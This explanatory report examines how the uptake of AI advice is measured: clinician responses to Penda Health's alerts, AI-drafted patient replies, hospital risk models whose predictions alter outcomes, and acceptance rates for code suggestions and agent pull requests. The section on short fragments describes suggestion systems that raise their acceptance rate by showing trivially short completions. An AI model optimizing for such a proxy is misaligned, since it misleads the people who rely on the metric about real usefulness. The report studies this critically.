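In 62% of these consultations, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. According to the safety review, they followed 58% of the harmful advice, at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Taken at face value, these rates are worse than choosing at random, because by the odds rule the advice clinicians followed would be more harmful on average than the advice they received.

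However, a later check of the most serious cases found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could "follow" such advice by leaving their plan unchanged, but had to change it to benefit from good advice. Part of the gap between 58% and 22% may therefore come from clinicians who stuck to their own decisions and so agreed with the AI without relying on it.

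The second version, from 2025, checks every consultation automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge, and the tool runs again if the clinician changes something. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning visits where the last signal in any category was still red. Its managers recognised that a clinician might leave a visit in red because they hadn't seen the alert, hadn't read it, or had read it and disagreed.

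To help tell these apart, Penda ran the tool in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access, logging its signals but not showing them. At first, both groups left 35 to 40% of visits in red, so showing the alerts made almost no difference. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. They then made the tool faster, coached clinicians, and told each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The underlying model was the same throughout, so the early rate mostly reflected how clinicians used the tool.

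A measure that managers watch this closely can improve even if care doesn't, because a clinician may be able to clear a red signal by changing only the notes. But independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, also found that those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the main study period than those without it.

The physicians rated whole visits, not individual alerts, but their ratings still give some evidence about ignored advice:

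| Final signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

These figures include the hidden signals from shadow mode. Visits left in red contained more errors, so the unheeded alerts were informative. The green row shows errors that no override log contains, because the tool gave no warning of them. These percentages are rough, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. For decisions about which tests to order, the colour made no significant difference.

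The successor study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), is a randomised trial with 9,691 patients. A panel of family physicians assessed 1,000 outputs with red alerts, including ones that clinicians had ignored, and considered 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the advice, partly followed 57.3% and didn't follow 23.2%.

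The panel judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians had rejected the advice in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions they had followed it fully or in part. Where they followed it in part, the panel may have objected to what they left out. A log that counted partial use as acceptance would show an acceptance rate of 77% and would count most of the decisions the panel judged unjustified as acceptances.

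Even so, the panel's approval doesn't prove that patients would have done better if clinicians had followed more of the advice. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinician didn't, and the difference wasn't significant after adjustment. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

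### AI-drafted replies to patients

Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which clinicians can edit, send or discard. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes 919 messages that clinicians sent in a Dutch-language trial. The clinicians started 58% of these from the AI's draft and the rest from a blank page. Only 43% of the replies that started from a draft kept more than a tenth of its text. The acceptance rate is therefore 58% if starting from the draft counts as acceptance, and 25% if the clinician must also keep more than a tenth of it.

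Neither figure measures the quality of the 390 unused drafts. A clinician may discard a correct draft because it is too long or too impersonal. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the AI wrote 103 words about a patient's knee and elbow pain, and the physician sent 59.

The amount of editing also doesn't show how serious a draft's problems were. In one example from the Dutch trial, a patient who had recently had norovirus needed to send in a stool sample. The AI suggested waiting until three weeks after the symptoms, and the clinician's reply advised four weeks after the virus. The clinician also added sympathy and an explanation of what would happen next, so a count of changed words would mostly measure those additions. If a clinician overlooked a wrong number and sent the draft unchanged, the count would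 be zero, as it would for a perfect draft.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Most used simulated messages or old ones with the patients' names removed, so reviewers could rate every draft, including those no one would have sent. They often rated the AI's replies as equal to or better than clinicians' replies. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Because the ratings don't capture clinicians' choices and the usage figures don't measure draft quality, a hospital would need to audit a sample of live drafts, along with the messages clinicians sent, to measure both.

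## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome that would test it

A pharmacist can check a duplicate drug alert long after the doctor responded to it, because the response doesn't change whether the drug was a duplicate. Predictions about the future are harder to check. If a system predicts that a patient will go into septic shock and a doctor prevents it with antibiotics, the patient's record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

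An altered outcome is one that changed because someone acted on the prediction it would have tested. In bail and lending, the outcome is simply missing. A hospital records an outcome for every patient, but not always the outcome that the prediction was about:

```
recorded outcome = outcome without treatment,  if the doctor does not treat
                   outcome with treatment,     if the doctor treats
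```

A blank at least warns the analyst that something is missing, whereas an altered outcome looks like any other entry.

Machine learning researchers call this performativity, a term that Perdomo and colleagues coined in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2024), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe verification bias as perhaps one of the earliest known forms of performativity, because a test result affects what doctors do next.

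### A correct model that looks wrong

Suppose a model flags 100 patients and correctly estimates that each has a 40% risk of septic shock without treatment. Treatment halves the risk, and clinicians treat 80 of the 100. Of those 80, 16 go into shock, as do 8 of the 20 untreated patients. The total is 24 cases, but the model predicted 40, so it seems to exaggerate the risk by two thirds.

If the clinicians had ignored the model and treated nobody, there would have been 40 cases and the model would have looked perfect. In general:

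```
observed rate = risk without treatment
                × (1 − share treated × share of cases that treatment prevents)
```

The model's measured accuracy therefore depends on how much clinicians trust it. If they treat 20 of every 100 flagged patients in the first year and 80 in the second, the rate of shock among flagged patients falls from 36% to 24%. Someone monitoring this rate might conclude that the model had gone out of date, although neither the model nor the patients had changed.

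Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue that the better a model and the treatments it prompts are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warn that refitting the model to the new data may not be the best response, since the refitted model can classify patients whom treatment saved as having been at low risk even without it.

Altered outcomes can also hide a model's errors. Suppose the untreated risk among flagged patients rises to 67% while the model still predicts 40%. If clinicians treat 80% of them and treatment still halves the risk, about 40% will go into shock, as predicted. The model now badly underestimates the untreated risk, but comparing its predictions with outcomes would reveal no error.

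Acting on predictions has changed outcomes in practice with TREWS, a system that predicts septic shock under standard care. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 finding that TREWS reduced deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to get antibiotics. Clinicians' earlier experience with TREWS affected how readily they used it, so the size of the distortion probably changes over time.

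### A harmful model that looks right

Predictions can also come true because people act on them, as when doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when a model can harm patients this way and still score well.

Their main example is a hypothetical cancer center that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer of them, because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and then treats only patients with a good prognosis, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center has stopped treating the patients who benefited. With some made-up numbers for 100 patients of each kind:

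| | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumor | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumor | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model scores better on discrimination, which is how well it separates survivors from non-survivors. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumors would do worse, and withholding treatment made them do much worse.

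Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature (such as fast or slow growth), one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. They assume that:

- before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one;
- with the model, doctors treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a cutoff;
- the mix of patients stays the same.

In this setting, the AUC is certain to stay the same or rise if treatment doesn't make the predicted outcome less likely in either group. Using the model does harm if it takes treatment away from a group that benefits or gives it to a group that treatment hurts. The radiotherapy model meets both conditions. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on old data, so a good validation study doesn't rule out harm.

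Because only one group's treatment changes, the change in AUC shows whether that group did better or worse:

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
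| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row. A septic shock model belongs in the bottom row if nobody got preventive treatment before the model was introduced. In that case, a falling AUC means the model is working, and a hospital would be wrong to withdraw it for that reason.

Few hospitals treated everyone or no one before they had a model, so this table is hard to apply directly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for working out afterwards whether a model that was never properly evaluated did harm. In their simulations, the AUC of harmful models stayed the same or rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects, which suggests that the problem doesn't require unusual conditions.

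Calibration is the other common measure. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% risk have the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal a change, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survived. But the septic shock model also loses its calibration, even though it is saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference to the outcome. A hospital that requires a model to stay perfectly calibrated after deployment therefore rules out any model that changes outcomes.

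The direction of the error is more informative. Fewer deaths than predicted suggest that the model is helping, and more deaths suggest that it is causing harm, but only if nothing else changed at the same time. A new drug or a different mix of patients could also produce either pattern.

### Why looking only at untreated patients fails

An analyst can exclude everyone who got treatment and compare the predictions with the remaining outcomes, which treatment did not alter. But the treated people's outcomes are then missing from the analysis, which brings back the problem of selective labels.

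Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, and the more clinicians trust the model, the truer this becomes. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and without treatment 40% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others would go into shock. Counting each flag as a prediction of shock, the model is wrong about 120 flagged patients and 40 others, an error rate of 16%. If clinicians treat only flagged patients and choose them at random, the untreated patients look like this:

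| | Clinicians treat 20% of flagged patients | Clinicians treat 90% of flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and untreated | 160 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong predictions among these | 136 | 52 |
| Error rate | 14.2% | 6.3% |

The model's error rate among untreated patients fell by more than half only because clinicians treated more of the patients for whom its predictions are often wrong. An apparent improvement like this could hide a real decline in the model's accuracy. Feng and colleagues found that monitoring the error rate among untreated patients can greatly delay the discovery of a fault.

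As in an audit sample, weighting can correct for the changing mix. Counting each of the 20 untreated flagged patients ten times restores the 16% error rate. But the analyst has to know how likely each patient was to get treatment, which changes with trust. Fewer high-risk patients remain untreated when the model is better, so a handful of people get most of the weight. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, a weighted method never detected the fault when trust was high, even with the exact weights.

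Clinicians' private information also biases the comparison, as judges' did. Suppose that of the 100 patients with a 40% predicted risk, 80 look ill and have a true risk of 45%, while 20 look well and have a true risk of 20%. The average true risk is 40%, as the model predicted. If clinicians treat the 80 who look ill, the analyst sees only the other 20, of whom 4 go into shock, and concludes that the model predicts twice the true risk. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the same bias in a model that predicts hospital readmission within 30 days. Among untreated patients, high-risk predictions look less reliable than they are, and low-risk predictions look more reliable.

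### Monitoring patients with the same predicted risk

Feng and colleagues propose monitoring calibration instead of the overall error rate. They still use only untreated patients, but they check whether patients with a given predicted risk have the outcome as often as they used to. Having few untreated high-risk patients makes this estimate less precise, but the change in the mix of patients doesn't bias it.

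They show that this works under either of two assumptions. One is "conditional exchangeability", which means that among patients with the same predicted risk, which ones are treated is unrelated to what would happen to them without treatment. This holds if clinicians decide from the prediction alone. The analyst can relax the assumption by comparing patients who also share other recorded characteristics, such as age. It fails in the example where clinicians treat the patients who look ill.

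"Time-constant selection bias" allows for private information, as long as the resulting error stays the same size over time. In that example, the rate among untreated patients is 20% when the true average risk is 40%, an error of 20 points. If the observed rate later rises to 30% and the error is still 20 points, the true risk has risen to 50%. The analyst therefore measures the 10-point increase correctly, despite underestimating the risk both times.

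Feng and colleagues show that the error can stay constant even if treatment rates change, but it doesn't have to. If clinicians treat only 50 of the 80 patients who look ill, the untreated group has 30 who look ill and 20 who look well. About 35% of this group goes into shock, so the error shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5. With a monitoring method that assumes a constant error, the rise from 20% to 35% would falsely indicate that the patients had become sicker.

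The monitoring procedure itself is a version of the CUSUM, or cumulative sum chart, which comes from industrial quality control. In a simplified form, it works as follows:

1. The analyst assumes that the model worked normally for an initial group of patients, and uses them to estimate how often the outcome occurs at each predicted risk.
2. For each new untreated patient, a computer subtracts the expected risk from the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). With an expected risk of 40%, a patient who goes into shock adds 0.6 and one who doesn't subtracts 0.4.
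3. It adds these numbers up over every run of patients that ends with the latest one, because nobody knows when a fault might have started, and keeps the total furthest from zero.
4. If that total passes a limit, an alarm goes off.

While the model works normally, the additions and subtractions roughly cancel. If the true risk rises from 40% to 50%, each patient adds 0.1 on average, or about 10 over 100 patients. The computer sets the limit by repeatedly simulating outcomes for the same patients as if nothing had changed, then choosing a value that chance alone would exceed only as often as the analyst will accept. Because the simulation uses the patients who went untreated, the limit adjusts when their mix changes.

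In simulations where the model's predictions were wrong mainly for high-risk patients, the procedure took longer to detect the problem when clinicians trusted the model more, because they were treating most of the patients whose outcomes would have revealed it.

### A test during the pandemic

Feng and colleagues tried the procedure on records of 2,434 patients from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, then left it unchanged. They used the next 200 patients to represent the normal period and accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. Monitoring started in mid-December 2019, and the alarm went off in late 2020.

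The researchers offer several possible causes: a change in how the anesthesia department gave anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, and the virus's effects on many patients' health. When they instead retrained the model continually and monitored it from October 2020, no alarm occurred, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59.

This shows that the procedure can run on real hospital data, but it is weak evidence that the procedure can handle outcomes changed by acting on predictions. The monitoring was simulated afterwards, so clinicians never saw the model's predictions and could not have acted on them. The researchers also assumed conditional exchangeability without testing it. A change in who gets anti-nausea drugs could break this assumption, so the alarm may partly reflect a change in which patients went untreated. An AUC of 0.54 is also barely above the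 0.5 expected from random guessing, so there was little accuracy to lose.

### What the alternatives cost

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by withholding the model's output in randomly chosen cases, as the Dane County court did with its printouts. The outcomes in those cases show what happens when nobody acts on the prediction.

Hiding predictions can harm patients. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, and clinicians treat 80% of those whose predictions they see but would treat only 20% without them. If the hospital hides the predictions for 100 of these patients, about 36 of them will go into shock instead of 24. The hospital can use those 100 patients to estimate the rate of shock, usually to within about nine percentage points. This rate is the risk under usual care (36%), not the untreated risk (40%), because clinicians still treat some patients on their own judgment.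 The developer has to specify which of the two the model predicts.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues also consider randomizing the treatment itself, which gives outcomes with and without treatment for comparable patients. Their example is a follow-up appointment within five days of leaving hospital. But few hospitals would randomize antibiotics for patients with suspected sepsis.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that the best test of whether a model is safe to deploy is a cluster randomized trial, in which some clinicians get the model and others don't. The trial compares the health of the two groups' patients, so it would reveal the harm done by the radiotherapy model. Randomizing by clinician also prevents clinicians from applying what they learn from the model to cases where its output is hidden. But a trial measures the benefit of using the model, not the accuracy of its predictions,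 and its result can go out of date.

A hospital that treats everyone above a certain risk score may not need to withhold anything to estimate the treatment's effect. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes comparing patients just above the cutoff with those just below it, as Albright did with Kentucky's risk scores. The design allows for models that keep learning, but the evidence for it so far comes from simulations. It estimates the effect of treatment only for patients near the cutoff, and it is less informative if clinicians often ignore the cutoff.

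A hospital can also run the model silently, without showing anyone its predictions, as in Penda Health's shadow mode. Before launch, this has little downside and delays the benefits without taking them away from anyone who already had them. But it can't show how clinicians will respond, and if the hospital switches the model on for everyone, the test ends just when trust and outcomes start to change. Keeping the model silent for some clinicians after launch has the same drawback as withholding output.

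Another option is to model the treatment's effect, so that the system predicts each patient's risk with and without treatment. This doesn't require withholding the prediction from any patient. In the septic shock example, an analyst who knows that treatment halves the risk would expect 16 cases among the 80 treated patients and 8 among the rest, which matches the 24 observed. But an analyst who wrongly believed that treatment prevents only a quarter of cases would expect 32 in total and attribute the difference to errors in the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that estimating treatment effects requires either large, detailed randomized trials or data that record everything relevant to the choice of treatment.

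Modeling treatment can also make predictions less accurate. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) gives the example of blood pressure drugs. Ordinary prediction models often associate these drugs with higher risk, probably because doctors give them to people who are already at risk. Forcing the model to use the drugs' true protective effect makes it fit the data less well. The paper suggests using an ordinary model for a patient's first risk estimate and a causal model for any later changes in treatment.

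Finally, the hospital can test the prediction against a surrogate outcome that doctors measure before treatment takes effect. For sepsis, this could be a blood culture taken before the first dose of antibiotics. The treatment can't alter this result, but many patients with sepsis have negative cultures, so a correct prediction may still look wrong. Doctors also choose whom to test, and if the model's warnings influence that choice, the surrogate also has selective labels.

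When a model already guides treatment, testing it by withholding a small random share of its predictions requires the fewest assumptions. This seems most defensible where a missed prediction does little harm. Where the harm could be greater, the hospital will probably have to rely on modeling treatment and on trials run before full deployment.

### What the FDA asks for

US regulators have not yet settled how companies should monitor AI devices in use. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 advises that manufacturers "in general" should have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finalizing it among its priorities for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Few companies seem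 to have such plans. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found monitoring plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions covered performance metrics, data sources and how people interact with the AI. Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices* (2025) notes that the request set no new expectations. The trade group AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring rules, MedTech Dive reported. In August 2026, the FDA again asked for views on monitoring in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI.

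Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already lets the FDA order a manufacturer to collect data on a device after it is sold. But the Paragon Institute (2025), a think tank, reports that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

The most concrete step so far is an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice, which the nonprofit ECRI (2026) announced on December 3, 2026. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a plan to analyze over 12 months of data from a group of US hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results will not be available for some time.

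One aim is to catch "drift", a decline in an algorithm's performance over time. A dashboard that compared only predictions and outcomes would show drift in the septic shock model as clinicians came to trust it, and an improvement in the radiotherapy model's AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticize the FDA's earlier principles because the monitoring those principles describe seems to center on predictive performance. The FDA funded the work by Feng and colleagues on this problem, and several of its scientists are among the authors. For ECRI to distinguish drift from successful treatment, hospitals would need to report who saw each prediction, which patients were then treated, and what happened to them.

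## Acceptance rate as a measure of code suggestions

Acceptance rate is the most popular measure of AI coding assistants. LeadDev's *The rise – and looming fall – of acceptance rate* (2025), an article for engineering managers, calls it the "de facto metric" for judging these tools. Measuring it does not involve checking the code, even though code is easier to check than a prediction of septic shock because anyone can run it.

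### From a pause in typing to accepted code

When a programmer pauses, an assistant such as Copilot may show a suggestion in grey text. Pressing a key, usually Tab, accepts it. Continuing to type counts as a rejection, even if the programmer never read the suggestion.

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, who all worked at GitHub, counted each step for 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks:

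| | Average per user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moments when a suggestion might fit | 13,085 | |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 | 14% of moments |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 | 27% of those shown |
| Mostly unchanged ten minutes later | 382 | 76% of those accepted |
| Completely unchanged ten minutes later | 241 | 48% of those accepted |

The 27% figure is the acceptance rate. As with Cursor, it depends partly on the rules for when to show a suggestion. It also counts code that the programmer accepts but deletes a minute later.

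The acceptance rate also depends on whether it counts suggestions or lines. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at the company accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines. If both figures cover the same suggestions, the accepted ones were on average about half as long as the rejected ones.

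Acceptance rate also varies with the time of day and week, even with the same model. Ziegler and colleagues found that US users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Habit seems to explain the difference, since people accepted more at the times when they usually programmed.

### Feeling productive

Earlier tools had tracked acceptance, but Ziegler and colleagues provided the main evidence for using it as a measure. They asked users how much they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and compared the answers with the usage data. Of all the measures they tried, acceptance rate had the highest correlation with perceived productivity, at 0.24. The share of accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged for ten minutes had a correlation of zero.

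This surprised the researchers, who offer a sensible explanation. A suggestion that needs rewriting can be a useful starting point, while a perfect but obvious line saves only a few keystrokes.

Still, a correlation of 0.24 means acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. Some of the correlation may arise because people who like Copilot both accept more suggestions and rate it more highly. The respondents were also a selected group. GitHub emailed 17,420 users and could match about 12% of them to a survey response, and these users accepted slightly more suggestions than others did.

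Developers can feel productive without writing correct code or saving time. Someone who accepts a plausible function with a hidden bug may feel productive at first but later have to spend time looking for the bug. The survey didn't test whether any of the code worked. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment with 25 participants in which Copilot had no measurable effect on how long tasks took, although people liked it. In a 2025 trial by the evaluator METR, which the next section covers, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

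GitHub's own experiment had a better result. Of 95 developers who built a simple web server, those with Copilot finished 55% faster. But *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, reports that every later study of a broader population has found a smaller gain.

### Deciding when to show a suggestion

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied when an assistant should withhold a suggestion. They had two weeks of data from 535 programmers at Microsoft who wrote Python with the August 2022 version of Copilot. The programmers accepted about a fifth of the 168,807 suggestions Copilot showed them.

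In the researchers' model, every suggestion costs the programmer time to wait for it and check it. It saves time only if the programmer accepts it and can edit it faster than they could have written the code. Copilot should therefore show a suggestion only if:

```
chance of acceptance > (waiting time + checking time)
                       ÷ (writing time − editing time)
```

For example, suppose the programmer waits one second for a suggestion and spends five seconds checking it. Writing the code would take 30 seconds and editing the suggestion would take 10, so accepting it would save 20 seconds. The suggestion is worth showing if the chance of acceptance is above 6 ÷ 20, or 30%.

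The researchers could estimate the chance of acceptance but not the times. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, and they expected writing and editing times to be even harder to predict. They therefore built a filter that uses only the chance of acceptance, so it treats a suggestion that would save ten minutes the same as one that would save two seconds if both are equally likely to be accepted.

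Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing, which the log doesn't record. A programmer who is thinking through a problem may reject a suggestion that they would have accepted a minute later. In an earlier study by the same team, 21 programmers went back over 1,096 suggestions and labeled their state at the time of each one, choosing from twelve options. Adding these labels raised a model's accuracy in predicting acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the programmers already knew which suggestions they had accepted when they chose the labels.

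### A higher rate from the same model

Mozannar and colleagues tested their filter on past data. At one setting, it would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. The researchers calculate that this would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, with no change to the model that writes the code:

```
22.5% × (1 − 0.529 × 0.087) ÷ 0.471 = 45.6%
```

Here 0.087 is the share of hidden suggestions that programmers had accepted, and 0.471 is the share of suggestions still shown. The researchers warn that they expect 45.6% to be an overestimate. A direct count from the same figures gives a lower number. Per 1,000 suggestions:

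| | Suggestions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden by the filter | 529 | 46 |
| Still shown | 471 | 179 |
| Total | 1,000 | 225 |

With the filter, the acceptance rate is 179 out of 471, or 38%. The formula gives a higher rate because it removes only 4.6% of the accepted suggestions, whereas the filter hides 46 out of 225, or 20%.

The filter raises the acceptance rate by more than two thirds, but programmers accept a fifth fewer suggestions. It could still be worth having, since it spares them 483 suggestions that they would have rejected. Whether that makes up for losing 46 that they would have accepted depends on the times that the researchers couldn't estimate, and they say only a study with users could settle it. GitHub has since built a minimal version of the filter into Copilot, so acceptance rates from before and after that change aren't comparable.

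### Why short fragments score well

An assistant can also use predicted acceptance to choose among suggestions. Suppose it has a five-line suggestion, and each line has an independent 80% chance of being what the programmer wants. The whole suggestion is right 33% of the time, but the first line alone is right 80% of the time. An assistant that maximizes acceptance would therefore show one line at a time. Ziegler and colleagues had already warned that cutting suggestions in half would raise the acceptance rate without helping anyone.

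Mozannar and colleagues took 164 Python problems with known solutions and cut each solution off at every possible point. A model trained on the Copilot data then scored how likely programmers were to accept each piece. Ideally, the complete solution would score highest. When the model had only the problem description, the length of the top-scoring piece varied almost evenly from very short to complete. When it also had the first one to three lines of the solution, the top-scoring piece ended within the first fifth of the solution in over 60 of the problems. In at least 40, it was a single token (a word, symbol or part of a word).

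Every piece of code came from a correct solution, so the model can't have preferred the short ones because they contained fewer mistakes. However, the model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions. If most of those were short, that could explain part of the preference.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. A later model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

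### The developer's past choices

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 66,000 suggestions that a large technology company's assistant made to 113 developers over six months. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted many before, or if many had been accepted in the same project. The length of a suggestion, its similarity to the code before it and the time it took to generate made no significant difference.

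The version of the code editor was the only feature measured at the moment of the suggestion that mattered, and acceptance was higher with older versions. The company says this is because its model had learned from old code and became less useful as programming libraries changed.

The researchers' own model predicted acceptance with 97.3% accuracy. Their results imply that developers accepted only about 10% of suggestions, so a model that always predicted rejection would already be right about 90% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the researchers' model was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

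This doesn't show that developers ignore quality. None of the features measured whether the code was correct or did what the developer wanted, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the log doesn't record the developer's intent. Mozannar and colleagues had richer data, including the text of each suggestion and Copilot's confidence in it. When they removed all information about the suggestion from their model, the model's chance of ranking an accepted suggestion above a rejected one fell from about 80% to 63%. Acceptance therefore depends on both the suggestion and the person.

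### Should companies still track it?

The case for acceptance rate is mostly practical. Sabrina Farmer, GitLab's chief technology officer, told LeadDev that companies paying for these tools want to know whether people use them, and that acceptance rate lets them compare products. Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog said it is easy to collect, and that any signal is better than none when a company first adopts a tool. Ziegler and colleagues recommend it for "coarse-grained monitoring", such as comparing small changes to a model.

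Laura Tacho, chief technology officer of the analytics company DX, replies that acceptance rate showed early on that the tools were useful, but that this question is now settled. Tacho strongly advises against using it as a key measure of productivity. Arbel also worries that developers will accept more suggestions just to look efficient.

Tracking acceptance rate seems reasonable when a company changes only the model and randomly assigns programmers to the old and new versions. A sharp drop would then suggest that something had gone wrong. Acceptance rate is much less useful for comparing products, because they may differ in their users and in the frequency and length of their suggestions.

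### When an agent writes the whole change

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Devin write whole changes to a program and submit them as pull requests, which someone can merge into the project or close. Merging a pull request is the equivalent of pressing Tab to accept a suggestion. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents and found that projects had merged 71.5% of them. The rate ranged from 43.0% for Copilot's agent to 82.6% for Codex.

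This gap may arise partly because developers screen the two tools' work at different stages. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) explain in *Will It Survive?* that developers review Codex's work before they open a pull request. With Copilot's agent, a developer assigns a task and then reviews the result. Codex drafts that developers discard before opening a pull request never enter the record, so the recorded ones may already have passed a first check. This would also help explain why, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), the median decision took under an hour for Codex and 13 hours for Copilot.

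The mix of tasks also affects the acceptance rate. Projects merged 84% of the agents' documentation changes, for example. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the submitter's attributes had the most influence on whether a pull request was merged, for both humans and agents.

A closed pull request doesn't necessarily mean that the agent failed. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read through 353 rejected ones and found clear failures by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% had other causes, such as someone else having already made the change, and 33.1% had no visible reason. These shares differed enough between agents to change the comparison:

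| | Codex | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests rejected | 29% | 46% |
| Rejections that were clear failures | 48% | 24% |
| Clear failures, as a share of all pull requests | 14% | 11% |

Devin's rejection rate was 17 points higher than Codex's, but its rate of clear failures was slightly lower. If every unexplained rejection was also a failure, the failure rates would be 24% for Codex and 25% for Devin. The samples are small, with 113 rejections for Codex and 153 for Devin, so the two agents may have failed about equally often.

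Agents sometimes get help from reviewers before their code is merged. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests. Reviewers had changed the code themselves in 7.7% of them, and the agent had revised it after feedback in another 7.7%. 79.1% showed no sign of either.

### Approvals without a reviewer

Merging a pull request is weak evidence of its quality if nobody examined it. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that among merged pull requests meant to make programs faster, the median time to merge was under two minutes for those by agents and 2.65 hours for those by humans.

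*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. This mostly reflects which projects use agents, rather than carelessness about AI code. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, 28.9% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of the humans'. In the remaining projects, the figure for agents was about 74%. Some developers may also have checked the code without leaving a record.

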